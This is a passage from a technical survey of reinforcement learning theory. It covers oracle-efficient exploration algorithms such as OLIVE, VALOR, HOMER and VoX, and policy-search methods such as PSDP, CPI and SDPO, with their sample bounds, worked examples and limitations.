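T(x'|x, a) = φ*(x, a) · μ*(x'),

where φ* and μ* produce vectors with d entries. The entries can be negative, as long as the products are valid probabilities. Every block MDP is a low-rank MDP with d equal to the number of hidden states. The converse fails badly: Mhammedi, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*, note that rewriting a low-rank MDP with non-negative vectors can make d exponentially larger. If the learner knows φ*, efficient algorithms exist that need a number of episodes polynomial in d. The difficult case is the one in which the learner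 has only a large class Φ of candidate feature maps and must explore in order to find out which one is right.

### OLIVE's search for a consistent value function

Jiang and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of episodes is enough for both kinds of environment. Their algorithm, OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), works with a class of N functions f(x, a), each predicting the total future reward after action a in x. The greedy policy π_f takes the action with the highest prediction under f.

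OLIVE tests whether the predictions of f at one step fit those at the next. Let some policy π choose the actions before step h, and let π_f choose the actions at steps h and h + 1. The average Bellman error of f is

E(f, π, h) = E[f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1})].

The true optimal value function has zero error for every π and h. But so may a bad function. If one action always pays 1 and another always pays 0, a function that predicts 0 everywhere is perfectly consistent as long as its greedy policy breaks ties in favour of the worthless action. OLIVE avoids being stuck with such functions by always trying the most optimistic candidate:

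1. Among the surviving functions, pick the f that predicts the highest value at the start of an episode.
2. Run π_f for a number of episodes and estimate the average Bellman error of f at every step. If these errors add up to at most 5ε/8, return π_f.
3. Otherwise pick a step h at which the error is at least 5ε/(8H). Run π_f again, but choose the action at step h uniformly at random.
4. Use importance weighting on the new episodes to estimate the error of every surviving function at step h. Discard the functions whose error is not close to zero, and return to the first step.

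Only one action per episode is random, so reweighting costs a factor of K instead of K^H.

A two-room example without sampling error shows why the loop ends quickly. At some step, the agent can be in room A or room B. The first optimistic function sends the agent to room A, where its predictions are wrong. OLIVE discards every function with a non-zero average error in room A. If a later candidate has an error at the same step, its policy must sometimes visit room B, because all the surviving functions are right on average in room A. OLIVE then discards every function that is wrong on average over this new mixture of rooms. The remaining functions are right on average in both rooms, so this step can't trigger another elimination. With M hidden states, each step can trigger at most M rounds of elimination.

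The argument needs only that the errors have M degrees of freedom. Jiang and colleagues arrange the errors at each step in an N × N table, with one row per function and one column per greedy policy, and call the largest rank of these tables the Bellman rank. It is at most the number of hidden states in a block MDP and at most d in a low-rank MDP. If the Bellman rank is M and the class contains the optimal value function, OLIVE returns a policy within ε of the best after about

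M²H³K·ln(N/δ)/ε²

episodes, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. With M, H and K all equal to 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 2^100 functions, this comes to about 7 billion.

Jiang and colleagues call computation OLIVE's biggest drawback. The algorithm evaluates all N functions to find the most optimistic one, then goes through the remaining functions again to discard the bad ones.

### Why standard oracles cannot run OLIVE

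Enumeration might be only the most naive way to run OLIVE. Dann and colleagues asked whether oracles could take its place. They rewrite the choice of the optimistic candidate as a search over a value function g(x) and a policy π:

maximise Ê₀[g(x)] subject to |Ê_i[K·1{a = π(x)}·(g(x) − r − g(x'))]| ≤ τ for every earlier round i.

Here Ê₀ averages over first observations, Ê_i averages over the records from round i, and τ is a small tolerance. Every constraint multiplies the unknown policy by the unknown value function. A classification oracle can optimise π for a fixed g, and other oracles can optimise g for a fixed π, but OLIVE has to optimise both together.

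Dann and colleagues prove that OLIVE cannot find this pair with polynomially many oracle calls unless P = NP. They consider tabular MDPs, in which the agent observes a small number of states directly and the classes contain every possible function and policy. The oracles are easy to implement in this setting. Cost-sensitive classification adds up the costs of each action in each state and chooses the cheapest, and least squares takes an average for each state. A linear-programming oracle, which maximises a linear objective under linear constraints, becomes an ordinary linear program with one variable per state. If OLIVE could find the pair with polynomially many calls, these routines could replace the oracles and OLIVE would run in polynomial time on every tabular MDP. That is impossible unless P = NP, because finding the pair is NP-hard even in tabular MDPs.

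The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". In the MDP, each variable has two end states, "true" and "false", one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each setting of its three variables that satisfies it. Each action leads, with equal probability, to one of the three end states that match its setting. At the start, the agent can test a variable, which leads to one of its two end states at random. It can also go to a chosen clause for a small penalty, or play "solve", which leads to a random clause without a penalty.

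Testing a variable reveals the average value of its two end states, but not which one gives the reward. The optimistic function can therefore assign the two states any rewards that sum to 1. For it to predict a value of 1 at the start, every clause must have an action whose three end states are all worth 1. This is possible exactly when a single setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses, so finding OLIVE's next candidate also solves the 3-SAT problem.

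The proof does exploit the fact that OLIVE's description leaves open how to break ties between equally optimistic functions and which of several inconsistent steps to work on. Dann and colleagues make both choices in the least favourable way, so that OLIVE gathers the constraints above and none that would reveal the answer.

The theorem shows that OLIVE is computationally hard, but not that the learning problem is. Its hard cases are small tabular MDPs, which other optimistic algorithms solve in polynomial time by dynamic programming. OLIVE is hard to run because it looks for one function and one policy that satisfy the constraints from all steps at once. An algorithm that works on one step at a time might avoid this.

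### VALOR and the linear-programming oracle

Dann and colleagues' own algorithm, VALOR (Values stored Locally for RL), does so for block MDPs whose hidden states change deterministically. Repeating a sequence of actions in these MDPs always leads to the same hidden state, although the observation differs each time. The agent can therefore return to a state as often as needed to collect a dataset there.

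The possible sequences form a tree with exponentially many branches, but at most M different hidden states occur at each step. VALOR explores the tree depth first and tries to recognise when a new branch leads to a state whose value it already knows. It has a class G of value functions that contains the optimal one, g*, and stores an estimated value for each state it has explored. When it reaches the end of a new branch, it collects some observations there and calls a linear-programming oracle twice:

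maximise, then minimise, Ê[g(x)] over g in G, subject to |Ê_D[g(x)] − V_D| ≤ tolerance for every stored dataset D at this step.

Suppose VALOR has already explored a room and found its value to be 0.7. Every g that satisfies the constraints then averages about 0.7 over observations from that room. If the new branch leads to the same room, both answers are close to 0.7, and VALOR records this value without going further. If the answers are far apart, it explores the branch. Because g* satisfies all the constraints, the recorded value is right whenever the two answers agree.

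Once VALOR has a value for each of the K states that can come next, it collects data by taking random actions in the current state. It adds the value of the next state to each immediate reward, and a cost-sensitive classification oracle finds the best policy for this one-step problem. This gives the current state's value, and VALOR moves back up the tree. VALOR avoids OLIVE's difficulty because it never optimises over the policy and the value function together.

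The functions in G may all agree on the value of a state that VALOR has never explored. This gives VALOR the state's value but not the action to take there. To detect such cases, VALOR computes a policy from all its stored data, runs it and compares the actual return with the predicted one. If the return falls short by more than ε/2, the policy probably reached an unexplored state, and VALOR repeats its search along the paths of those episodes. It needs at most MH repetitions.

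VALOR makes on the order of MH²/ε classification calls and K times as many linear-programming calls, ignoring logarithms. With M, H and K equal to 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 and 100,000. The required accuracy is demanding, of order ε²/(MH³), or one part in a million. The sample bound has also become much worse:

M³H⁸K·ln(|G||Π|/δ)·ln³(1/δ)/ε⁵

episodes, or about 4 × 10^20 for two classes of 2^100 members. Part of the increase comes from errors in the stored values, which add up from step to step. A variant in the same paper replaces the stored values with the returns of a single policy that VALOR's successor keeps near-optimal in all explored states. It needs about M³H³K/ε² episodes times the logarithm of the class sizes, or 10^11 in the example, but it assumes more about the policy class and requires an oracle that fits one policy to several datasets at once.

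For linear value functions, a standard solver can serve as the linear-programming oracle. For neural networks, the oracle must solve a non-convex problem with a constraint for every stored dataset, which is further from everyday practice than fitting a network to labelled examples. VALOR also depends on deterministic transitions. If actions have random results, the agent can't reliably return to a chosen state, and Dann and colleagues give an example in which constraints on average values make this kind of search miss a high-value state.

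### HOMER and the detection of fake transitions

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with random transitions by setting rewards aside at first. Their algorithm, HOMER, begins by learning a policy cover, a small set of policies that contains, for every hidden state, one that reaches it at least half as often as any policy could. It then looks for the policy that earns the most reward.

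HOMER needs some way to tell hidden states apart without seeing them, and it gets this from a prediction task. It collects pairs of transitions, (x₁, a₁, x₁') and (x₂, a₂, x₂'), and tosses a coin for each pair. On heads it stores the real transition (x₁, a₁, x₁') with label 1. On tails it stores a fake one, (x₁, a₁, x₂'), with label 0. A least-squares oracle then learns to predict the label. The best possible prediction is

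T(s'|s, a) / (T(s'|s, a) + ρ(s')),

where s and s' are the hidden states behind the two observations and ρ(s') is how often s' occurs as the next state in the data.

In the door example, suppose the door always starts shut and the robot pushes or waits with equal probability. Waiting leaves the door shut, so 45% of the next pictures show an open door. For a picture of an open door, the best prediction is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45), or about 0.67, after a push and 0 after waiting. For a picture of a shut door, it is 0.15 after a push and 0.65 after waiting. Lighting and camera noise don't affect these predictions. HOMER forces the predictor to compress each observation to one of N labels, so it can match these predictions only if open-door and shut-door pictures never share a label.

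The labels may not exactly match the hidden states, but they are good enough for exploration. Misra and colleagues show that if two observations share a label, any policy that reaches one as often as possible also reaches the other as often as possible. HOMER can therefore treat each label as a single destination.

HOMER builds its policy cover one step at a time. To explore step h, it runs a randomly chosen policy from the cover for the previous step, takes a random action and uses the resulting transitions to learn the labels. For each label it then defines an internal reward, equal to 1 if the agent arrives at an observation with that label and 0 otherwise. The subroutine PSDP, which the next section describes, uses a classification oracle to find a policy for each internal reward. PSDP optimises the whole policy from the first step, because the best way to reach a state need not begin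 with the best way to reach any earlier state. These policies form the cover for step h. After the last step, HOMER calls PSDP once more with the environment's actual reward.

HOMER works for any block MDP in which some policy reaches each hidden state with probability at least η. The policy class must also contain an optimal action rule for every internal reward. The number of episodes is polynomial, with a leading term of N⁸K⁴H/η³. Rohatgi and Foster later removed the need for η and replaced HOMER's oracles with a weaker one, regression on pairs of observations. HOMER's regression oracle must optimise over functions with a discrete bottleneck, which is a non-convex problem even when the functions on either side of the bottleneck are simple.

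### The combination-lock experiment

Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on an environment they call a diabolical combination lock. It has up to 100 steps and ten actions, with three hidden states at each step, two good and one bad. In each good state, one action leads to a random good state at the next step. The other nine lead to the bad state, and the agent can't get back to a good one. An agent that makes no mistakes receives a reward of 1 at the end. The first mistake gives a reward of 0.1 with probability one half, which encourages a short-sighted learner to fail early.

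Random play over 100 steps opens the lock with probability 10^-100. Memorising a sequence of actions doesn't help either, because the two good states usually require different actions and the environment chooses between them at random. The agent has to recognise its state from an observation of 128 numbers. The observation encodes the state and the step with added noise, and a fixed rotation scrambles the result.

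Each algorithm had 10 million episodes to find a policy worth at least half of the maximum. Two popular deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C and PPO, failed on every lock with more than three steps. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar observations, both solved locks of up to 25 steps but failed at 50 and 100. An earlier algorithm with guarantees for a narrower class of block MDPs failed at every length because it could not distinguish the two good states. Only HOMER solved every lock, including the one with 100 steps. It also correctly gave the two good states the same label at step 8 of one lock, where they happened to have the same correct action and were therefore equivalent.

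Misra and colleagues used no exact oracles. They trained linear policies by regression and used a small neural network to detect fake transitions. Even with N = 3, the leading term of the sample bound is about 5 × 10^10 for the longest lock, ignoring constants, so HOMER did far better than its guarantee. But the observations were easy for the oracles, because a linear map can undo the rotation and recover the state from the noisy encoding. Camera images require a much more complicated decoder. The experiment is good evidence that HOMER's exploration works when the oracles do, but it gives little indication of how well the oracles would do on harder observations.

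### Min-max oracles for low-rank environments

In a low-rank MDP there may be no small set of hidden states to label, so the learner has to find a good feature map in Φ instead. It has a useful property to look for. Take any function f of the next observation. By the definition of a low-rank MDP, its expected value is

E[f(x')|x, a] = φ*(x, a) · w_f,

where the vector w_f is the sum (or integral) of μ*(x')f(x') over all x'. With the right features, then, the learner can predict every function of the next observation by linear regression.

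In 2021 Modi and colleagues turned this property into a training objective for their algorithm MOFFLE. Let err(φ, f) be the squared error of the best linear prediction of f(x') from the features φ(x, a). The learner solves

min over φ in Φ, max over f in F, of err(φ, f) − min over φ' in Φ of err(φ', f).

The outer minimisation selects a feature map that does well on the hardest test function in F. The subtracted term removes the error caused by randomness in the environment, which no feature map could avoid. Without it, the maximum would select the noisiest function rather than the one that exposes a flaw in φ.

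For a fixed φ and f, computing err(φ, f) is an ordinary linear regression, but searching over feature maps and test functions requires a min-max oracle. The search is a game between two function classes, and when both consist of neural networks, the objective is neither convex in φ nor concave in f. Training can then cycle or settle on a feature map that does well only against the test functions tried so far. There is still some hope of implementing the oracle in practice, since the 2022 method BRIEE used this objective for block MDPs and, according to Mhammedi and colleagues, got encouraging experimental results.

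MOFFLE's guarantee requires non-negative features. Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm, VoX, was the first to use the objective for low-rank MDPs in general. It explores with d policies that form a barycentric spanner. This means that the average feature vector of any policy π is a combination of the vectors of these d policies, with all coefficients between −C and C. The probability of reaching an observation x' at the next step is the inner product of μ*(x') with the average feature vector, so for π it is

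β₁·P₁(x') + … + β_d·P_d(x') ≤ C·d·max_i P_i(x'),

where P_i(x') is the probability under the i-th policy. At least one of the d policies therefore reaches x' at least 1/(Cd) times as often as π does. VoX uses C = 2, so with ten features its policies reach everything at least a twentieth as often as the best policy could, apart from approximation errors. Finding the spanner takes on the order of d·ln(d/ε) policy optimisations, each of which VoX reduces to regression with the help of PSDP.

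All of this is computationally efficient if the min-max oracle is. The number of episodes is polynomial but enormous, at d^13·K²H⁶(d + ln|Φ|)/ε², which is about 10^25 when d, K and H are 10, ε is 0.1 and there are 2^100 feature maps. MOFFLE's bound includes the factor K^32. Exponents this large mostly reflect how hard it is to analyse errors that pass back and forth between feature learning and exploration. Nobody would run the algorithms with the sample sizes from the theorems.

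Assuming a second class that contains μ* avoids the min-max problem, because the learner can then fit the transition probabilities directly by maximum likelihood, a more familiar kind of oracle. Rep-UCB, from 2022, does this and needs about d⁴K²H⁵/ε² episodes times the logarithm of the class sizes. But μ* describes how the environment generates observations, so in the door example the learner would need a class that contains the exact distribution of camera pictures just to find out whether the door is open.

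### Separating estimation from planning

The remaining approach splits the work into an estimation problem, which looks like supervised learning, and a planning problem of deciding what to do next. This makes it easier to see where the intractable part is.

GOLF, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced in 2021, keeps OLIVE's optimism but tests consistency with ordinary least squares. For a candidate f, the regression target at step h is the immediate reward plus f's highest prediction at step h + 1. The candidate survives if, at every step, its predictions fit these targets almost as well as the best function in the class. GOLF then runs the greedy policy of the most optimistic survivor. It assumes that the class is complete, meaning that the class contains the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each of its members. The sample bound depends on the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which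 Steier treats as the most general of the standard complexity measures for rich function classes.

GOLF can test any one candidate efficiently with a least-squares oracle. But it lacks an efficient way to find the most optimistic candidate that passes, because the targets change with the candidate and the tests link each step to the next. Mhammedi and colleagues describe this kind of optimism as intractable even with an optimisation oracle for the feature class.

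The Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin proposed in 2021, replaces optimism with an explicit trade-off between losing reward and gaining information. The learner has a class of possible models of the environment and a current estimate m̂. It chooses a distribution p over policies that solves

min over p, max over m, of E[V_m(π_m) − V_m(π) − γ·D²(m(π), m̂(π))], with π drawn from p.

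Here V_m(π) is the value of π in model m, π_m is the best policy for m, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the episodes that π generates under m differ from those under m̂. The coefficient is the value of this min-max problem. If it is small, whichever model is true, the learner either loses little reward or sees data that correct its estimate. The accompanying algorithm, E2D, has regret of at most T times the coefficient plus γ times the total estimation error.

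SquareCB's analysis has the same structure. In a contextual bandit with K actions, the coefficient is of order K/γ, and inverse-gap weighting gives an explicit formula for a suitable p. Over many steps there is usually no such formula. E2D has to solve a minimax problem, minimising over distributions on all policies and maximising over all models, and the coefficient's definition provides no method for solving it. Estimation is also demanding because E2D, like SquareCB, calls an online oracle in every round, and according to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* it remains unclear how to build one for deep networks.

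That paper, from May 2026, tries to make both halves cheap. Its estimation oracle fits a model to a batch of episodes, for example by maximum likelihood. Its planning oracle returns the mixture of policies that maximises

estimated value + (1/η)·Σ ln(estimated visits to (s, a) + β),

with the sum over all state-action pairs. The logarithm falls steeply when the expected number of visits is close to zero, so the planner has a strong incentive to visit every pair that it can reach at least occasionally. Here η sets the balance between exploration and reward, and β keeps the logarithm finite.

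The algorithm works in epochs of H segments. In segment h it calls the planning oracle, runs the resulting mixture, fits a model and keeps only the part that describes step h. Its regret is of order √T, and it makes on the order of H·log log T calls to each oracle if T is known in advance. An earlier method from 2024 needed S²K times as many planning calls, a factor of 100,000 for an environment with S = 100 states and K = 10 actions.

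The saving in oracle calls is real, but the constants in the regret bound are too large for the guarantee to be meaningful at any practical scale. The bound contains the factor 10,000·(H + 1)⁵S⁵K⁵. Even with two states, two actions and two steps, it improves on the trivial bound of T only after more than 10^30 episodes.

The planning oracle is also a stronger assumption than it looks. The paper notes that interior-point methods can efficiently solve problems with such logarithmic terms, but its theorem assumes that the oracle attains the maximum over all mixtures of policies. A single policy has to do well on both the value estimated from the previous epoch's model and the visits estimated from the current one, so the usual dynamic programming for one model does not apply directly. An extension to infinitely many states has regret of order T^(3/4) and covers linear MDPs, which are low-rank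 MDPs whose feature map the learner already knows. In a block MDP with an unknown decoder, the learner could not write down the planning objective, because it does not know which states to sum over.

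## Searching a policy class with an optimisation oracle

The algorithms in the previous section rely on classes of value functions, decoders or feature maps, all of which describe the environment in some way. A learner can also start with nothing but a policy class Π. This is closer to how people train policy networks in practice: they repeatedly adjust the network to minimise an objective estimated from recent episodes. Nobody guarantees that the network can represent the optimal policy, so the realistic target is the best policy in Π. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, treat each update as a call to an oracle:

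π_{k+1} ≈ argmin over π in Π of Φ̂_k(π).

The oracle minimises whatever objective Φ̂_k it receives, but the learner can't easily construct an objective whose minimiser is the desired policy.

### An objective built from rollouts

Here we count costs instead of rewards. J(π) is the average total cost of an episode under π, which the learner wants to make small. Policies may be random, and π(a|x) is the probability of taking action a after observation x. Episodes have no fixed length. They continue after each step with probability 1 − 1/H, so H is now their average length.

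To build Φ̂_k, the learner collects N records with its current policy π_k. For each record it does the following:

1. It runs π_k and, after each step, stops with probability 1/H. The observation where it stops is x_i.
2. It picks one of the K actions uniformly at random.
3. It follows π_k until the episode ends and adds up the costs since x_i.

The estimate Q̂_i(a) is K times this sum for the action taken and 0 for the others, which is the importance weighting of the contextual bandit. The objective is

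Φ̂_k(π) = (1/N)·Σ_i [H·Σ_a π(a|x_i)·Q̂_i(a) + (1/η)·D(π(·|x_i), π_k(·|x_i))],

where D measures how far π's action probabilities are from π_k's, and the step size η controls how much the policy may change. Without the distance term, this is the cost-sensitive classification problem from the section on one-step decisions.

The true cost J(π) depends on which observations π itself would encounter and on what π would do afterwards. Φ̂_k uses π_k for both. Suppose that going left leads to room A, where every action costs 0.5, and going right leads to room B, where left costs 1 and right costs nothing. If the current policy always goes left, its records never include room B. Going right at the start also appears worse than going left, because the current policy would then go left in room B, at a cost of 1. The best policy goes right twice at no cost, but no amount of data from the current policy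 would lead the oracle to it.

Reweighting whole episodes of random actions would give an unbiased estimate of J for every policy, but for episodes of fixed length H, the number of episodes needed grows as K^H. Φ̂_k needs far less data because it estimates something simpler than J.

### Working backwards with PSDP

In Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell and colleagues introduced in 2003, the learner reaches room B by starting there. Episodes last H steps, and PSDP assumes that the learner can start at any step h from a reset distribution μ_h over observations.

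PSDP starts with the last step, H. It draws observations from μ_H, tries random actions and calls a classification oracle to find the rule with the lowest loss for that step. Then it moves to step H − 1, draws observations from μ_{H−1}, takes one random action and follows the rule just learned. It continues back to the first step, with one oracle call per step. As in OLIVE, reweighting increases the number of samples needed by only a factor of K.

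*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) states the two conditions under which PSDP needs only polynomially many samples. The first is a coverage condition called concentrability. If d_h^π(x) is the probability that π reaches x at step h, the ratio d_h^π(x)/μ_h(x) must be at most some constant C for every policy in Π, every step and every observation. The second, policy completeness, requires that for every policy in Π and every step, Π contains a rule that picks the best action at every observation, assuming that the given policy takes over afterwards.

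A short calculation shows where each condition enters. Let π̂ be PSDP's policy and π* the optimal one, and let Q_h(x, a) be the cost of playing a at step h and following π̂ from then on. The excess cost of π̂ is exactly

J(π̂) − J(π*) = Σ_h E[Q_h(x, π̂(x)) − Q_h(x, π*(x))],

with x drawn from the observations that π* reaches at step h. Replacing Q_h(x, π*(x)) with the smaller min_a Q_h(x, a) can only increase the sum, and it makes every term non-negative. Averaging over μ_h instead then changes each term by a factor of at most C. By completeness, some rule in Π achieves the minimum at every observation, so a good oracle makes each average at most a small α. The total excess is therefore at most C·H·α. With C = 4 and H = 20, an excess of 0.1 requires α = 0.00125.

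Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a two-step example to show what can go wrong when Π contains the optimal policy but is not complete. In one version, Π has two policies, "always 0" and "always 1". From the real starting state, action 1 leads to a cost of 0 and action 0 to a cost of 1. Three quarters of the resets at the first step go to a decoy state that the agent never reaches in a normal episode. At the decoy, action 0 has a cost of 0. Action 1 leads to a second decoy, where action 1 has a cost of 0 and action 0 has a cost of 1. "Always 1" is therefore optimal in every state.

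Suppose that only one in a million of the second-step resets goes to the second decoy, and that actions make no difference at the others. At step 2, both actions will probably have the same average cost in PSDP's samples, so it may choose 0. At step 1, action 0 then has an average cost of 1/4 over the resets, while action 1 has an average cost of 3/4 because it now fails at the decoy. PSDP returns "always 0", which has the full cost of 1 from the real start. The right choice at step 1 would have been action 1 at the start and action 0 at the decoy, but no policy in Π does this.

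Such decoys are ruled out when the reset distribution is a mixture of the state distributions that policies in Π induce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that even then, PSDP's worst-case sample complexity grows as C to a power proportional to H.

Completeness is also an odd assumption for a neural network. In *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, Gene Li complains that the corresponding condition for value functions can fail when a single function is added to the class. The same is true here, since each new policy brings a new set of best responses that the class must contain. A larger network can therefore violate a condition that a smaller one satisfies.

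### Small steps with Conservative Policy Iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route with Conservative Policy Iteration (CPI). The oracle finds the policy π̃ that minimises the rollout objective without the distance term. CPI then moves only part of the way towards it:

π_{k+1} = (1 − η)·π_k + η·π̃.

At every observation, the new policy follows π̃ with probability η and the old policy otherwise. For small η it visits nearly the same observations as the old policy, so the objective's prediction is nearly right. If the predicted improvement from switching completely to π̃ is g, then with the constants in Sherman and colleagues' analysis, the actual improvement is at least ηg − 4H³η². This bound is largest at η = g/(8H³), where it equals g²/(16H³). For H = 10 and g = 0.1, CPI would give π̃ a weight of 1/80,000,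 and the guaranteed improvement would be less than one millionth.

Each step gains on the order of g², so the promised improvement must fall below ε within about 1/ε² steps. A small promised improvement doesn't by itself make the policy good. In the two-room example, it is zero from the start. CPI's guarantee therefore also needs completeness and coverage, where coverage means that the episodes' starting distribution includes the observations the optimal policy visits. The catalogue *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* on Langford's website accordingly lists CPI as a reduction to regression, and PSDP as a reduction to binary classification, "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution".

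If completeness holds only approximately, the guarantee has an error floor of order ε_comp times the coverage ratio, however many steps CPI takes. Here ε_comp is the largest amount by which the best response in Π falls short of the best response overall, averaged over the observations that the current policy visits. According to Sherman and colleagues, every earlier guarantee for this family of methods relied on completeness, either directly or through such an error term.

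### Policy learning as gradient descent

Sherman and colleagues replace both conditions with one about the shape of J. They treat a policy as a long list of action probabilities, one for every action at every observation, and J as a function of that list. By the policy gradient theorem, a standard result from 1999,

⟨∇J(π_k), π⟩ = H·E[Σ_a π(a|x)·Q_k(x, a)],

where x follows the distribution of observations under π_k, and Q_k(x, a) is the cost of taking a and then following π_k. The right-hand side is the average of the first term in Φ̂_k. An oracle call on Φ̂_k is thus an approximate gradient step on J, constrained to stay in Π. The step takes place in the space of policies and not in the space of network weights, so the analysis doesn't depend on how the network represents them. Sherman and colleagues also measure distances between policies by averaging over the observations that the current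 policy visits, which keeps the number of possible observations out of the bounds.

Gradient steps can get stuck, so some assumption has to exclude bad stopping points. Theirs is variational gradient dominance (VGD). It holds with constants ν and ε_vgd if every π in Π satisfies

J(π) − min over π* in Π of J(π*) ≤ ν · max over π̃ in Π of ⟨∇J(π), π − π̃⟩ + ε_vgd.

The left side is how much worse π is than the best policy in the class. The maximum on the right is the largest improvement, as estimated from the gradient, from switching to another policy in the class. If π is worse than the best policy by more than ε_vgd, this estimate must therefore be positive, and ν limits how small it can be. In the two rooms, "always left" is 0.5 worse than the best policy and the estimated improvement is zero, so ε_vgd must be at least 0.5.

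Completeness and coverage together imply VGD, with ν equal to H times the coverage ratio and ε_vgd = 0. The converse is false. In *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025), the same three researchers construct a small environment with ν = 1 and ε_vgd = 0, in which gradient steps converge to the best policy in the class. Earlier error bounds based on completeness are at least 10H in this environment, which makes them uninformative because a policy's total cost is at most H.

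With this condition, Sherman and colleagues analyse three main algorithms:

- Steepest Descent Policy Optimization (SDPO) minimises Φ̂_k with a squared distance as its penalty.
- CPI keeps its original form but uses step sizes of about 2ν/k. This makes it a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method that minimises a linear approximation and moves part of the way towards the answer.
- Doubly Approximate CPI (DA-CPI) makes a second oracle call in each iteration, which fits a single new policy to CPI's mixture.

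| Algorithm | Excess cost after T iterations | Policies in memory | Needs convex Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, original analysis | D/√T + ε_comp·D | T | no |
| CPI, new step sizes | ν²/T + νε + ε_vgd | T | no |
| SDPO | ν²/T^(2/3) + νT^(1/6)√ε + ε_vgd | at most 2 | yes |
| DA-CPI | ν²/T^(2/3) + ν²ε^(2/3)T^(2/3) + ε_vgd | at most 2 | yes |

D is the coverage ratio and ε is the error of each oracle call, including error from finite data. The entries leave out constants and powers of H and K. In the last two rows, one error term grows with T, so running longer eventually stops helping. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and ν = 1, SDPO's first two terms balance at about 0.004 after roughly 4,000 iterations.

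CPI has the best rate but keeps every policy it has produced, because its current policy is a mixture of them all. The full bound for the new step sizes is 8(2ν² + 1)H³/T plus the error terms. With ν = 1 and H = 10, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 240,000 iterations, and the learner would have to store as many neural networks. Sherman and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion than oracle efficiency. An algorithm is actor-oracle efficient if the time to evaluate its objective for a given policy doesn't depend on the number of states, and if it keeps only a constant number of policies in memory. SDPO and DA-CPI satisfy this, but CPI does not. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) makes the related point that CPI lacks a version for function approximation that keeps its guarantee of improvement at every step. DA-CPI has a weaker guarantee, which bounds only the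 error of the policy it finally returns.

CPI's excess cost shrinks as n^(−1/3) and that of SDPO and DA-CPI as n^(−2/15), where n is the number of time steps in the environment. To halve the error, CPI needs 8 times as much data and the other two need about 180 times as much. SDPO's bound also contains the factor ν²K²H⁷. With ν = 1, two actions and H = 10, the bound guarantees an excess cost of 0.1 only after more than 10^64 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sherman and colleagues say that the rates were not their main concern and expect others to tighten them. In its current form, the theorem establishes polynomial dependence but little about practical training.

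### Measuring gradient dominance

One attraction of VGD is that researchers can estimate ν during training, whereas coverage ratios are nearly impossible to measure in a large environment. Sherman and colleagues ran SDPO with ten random seeds in each of four small environments: the control tasks Cartpole and Acrobot, and simplified versions of the Atari games Space Invaders and Breakout. In each iteration, they trained a second network to find the policy with the largest improvement, as estimated from the gradient, and divided the current excess cost by that improvement. The ratio stayed moderate throughout and fell to about 1 or below as training converged.

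This is encouraging, but the measurement leaves out the hardest part of the condition. Excess cost was measured against the best policy found in the same run, so a run that ends in a poor local optimum can still show a small ν. The whole shortfall is counted in ε_vgd, which was not measured. Runs on Cartpole and Acrobot always reached the global optimum, but the two Atari-style games had local optima, and Sherman and colleagues accept that VGD may not hold globally there. The definition also covers every policy in Π, while the experiment checked only those along the training path.

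The experiments also used a more accurate objective than the theorems do. The code restarted the simulator from each recorded state and averaged 5 to 20 episodes for every action, whereas the theorems assume one random action per record.

### Convex classes and neural networks

The bounds for SDPO and DA-CPI assume that Π is convex. This means that if two policies belong to Π, so does every policy that follows the first with a fixed probability at each observation and the second otherwise. The set of all possible policies is convex, but the set of policies that a neural network with a fixed architecture can represent generally is not.

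An example with a one-number observation x and two actions shows this. Each policy in the class chooses "right" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w(x−b))), an S-shaped curve with slope w and midpoint b. If we mix the policies with w = 10, b = −1 and w = 10, b = 1 equally, the probability of "right" rises to 0.5 near x = −1, stays there until about x = 1, and then rises to 1. No single S-curve has such a plateau, so the mixture lies outside the class.

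A larger network could represent this mixture closely, and very large networks might be nearly convex in this sense, but the theorems don't quantify how much a small violation matters. Replacing Π with all mixtures of its members would satisfy the assumption, but a policy in that class may consist of many networks, which brings back the memory problem of CPI. DA-CPI can reveal a violation, because its second oracle call fits one policy to a mixture, and in a convex class a perfect oracle would do this with zero error. If a well-trained network can't get close to zero error, the assumption is probably false for that class of networks.

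### A tree that defeats every oracle

All these conditions exclude environments in which the data contain no useful signal. The simplest such environment is the tree from the previous section, in which only one leaf gives a reward. If the tree is binary with depth 30 and Π contains every fixed sequence of left and right turns, there are 2^30 policies, or about 10^9. ln|Π| is then only about 21, but the learner has to try about half a billion leaves on average before it finds the reward.

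Until then, every episode has the same return. All untried leaves look equally good, so even a perfect oracle can only choose among them arbitrarily. The gradient doesn't help much either. At the policy that turns left or right at random, the gradient gives an estimated improvement of 30/2^30 from switching to the correct sequence, although the real improvement is almost 1. If Π also includes the random policy, VGD without an error floor requires ν to be at least 36 million.

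In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) identify the property of Π that makes such a tree possible. This property, the spanning capacity, is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at a single step in any one environment with deterministic transitions. It is 2^30 for the sequences in the tree. An adversary can hide a reward at any one of these pairs, and each episode visits only one of them at that step.

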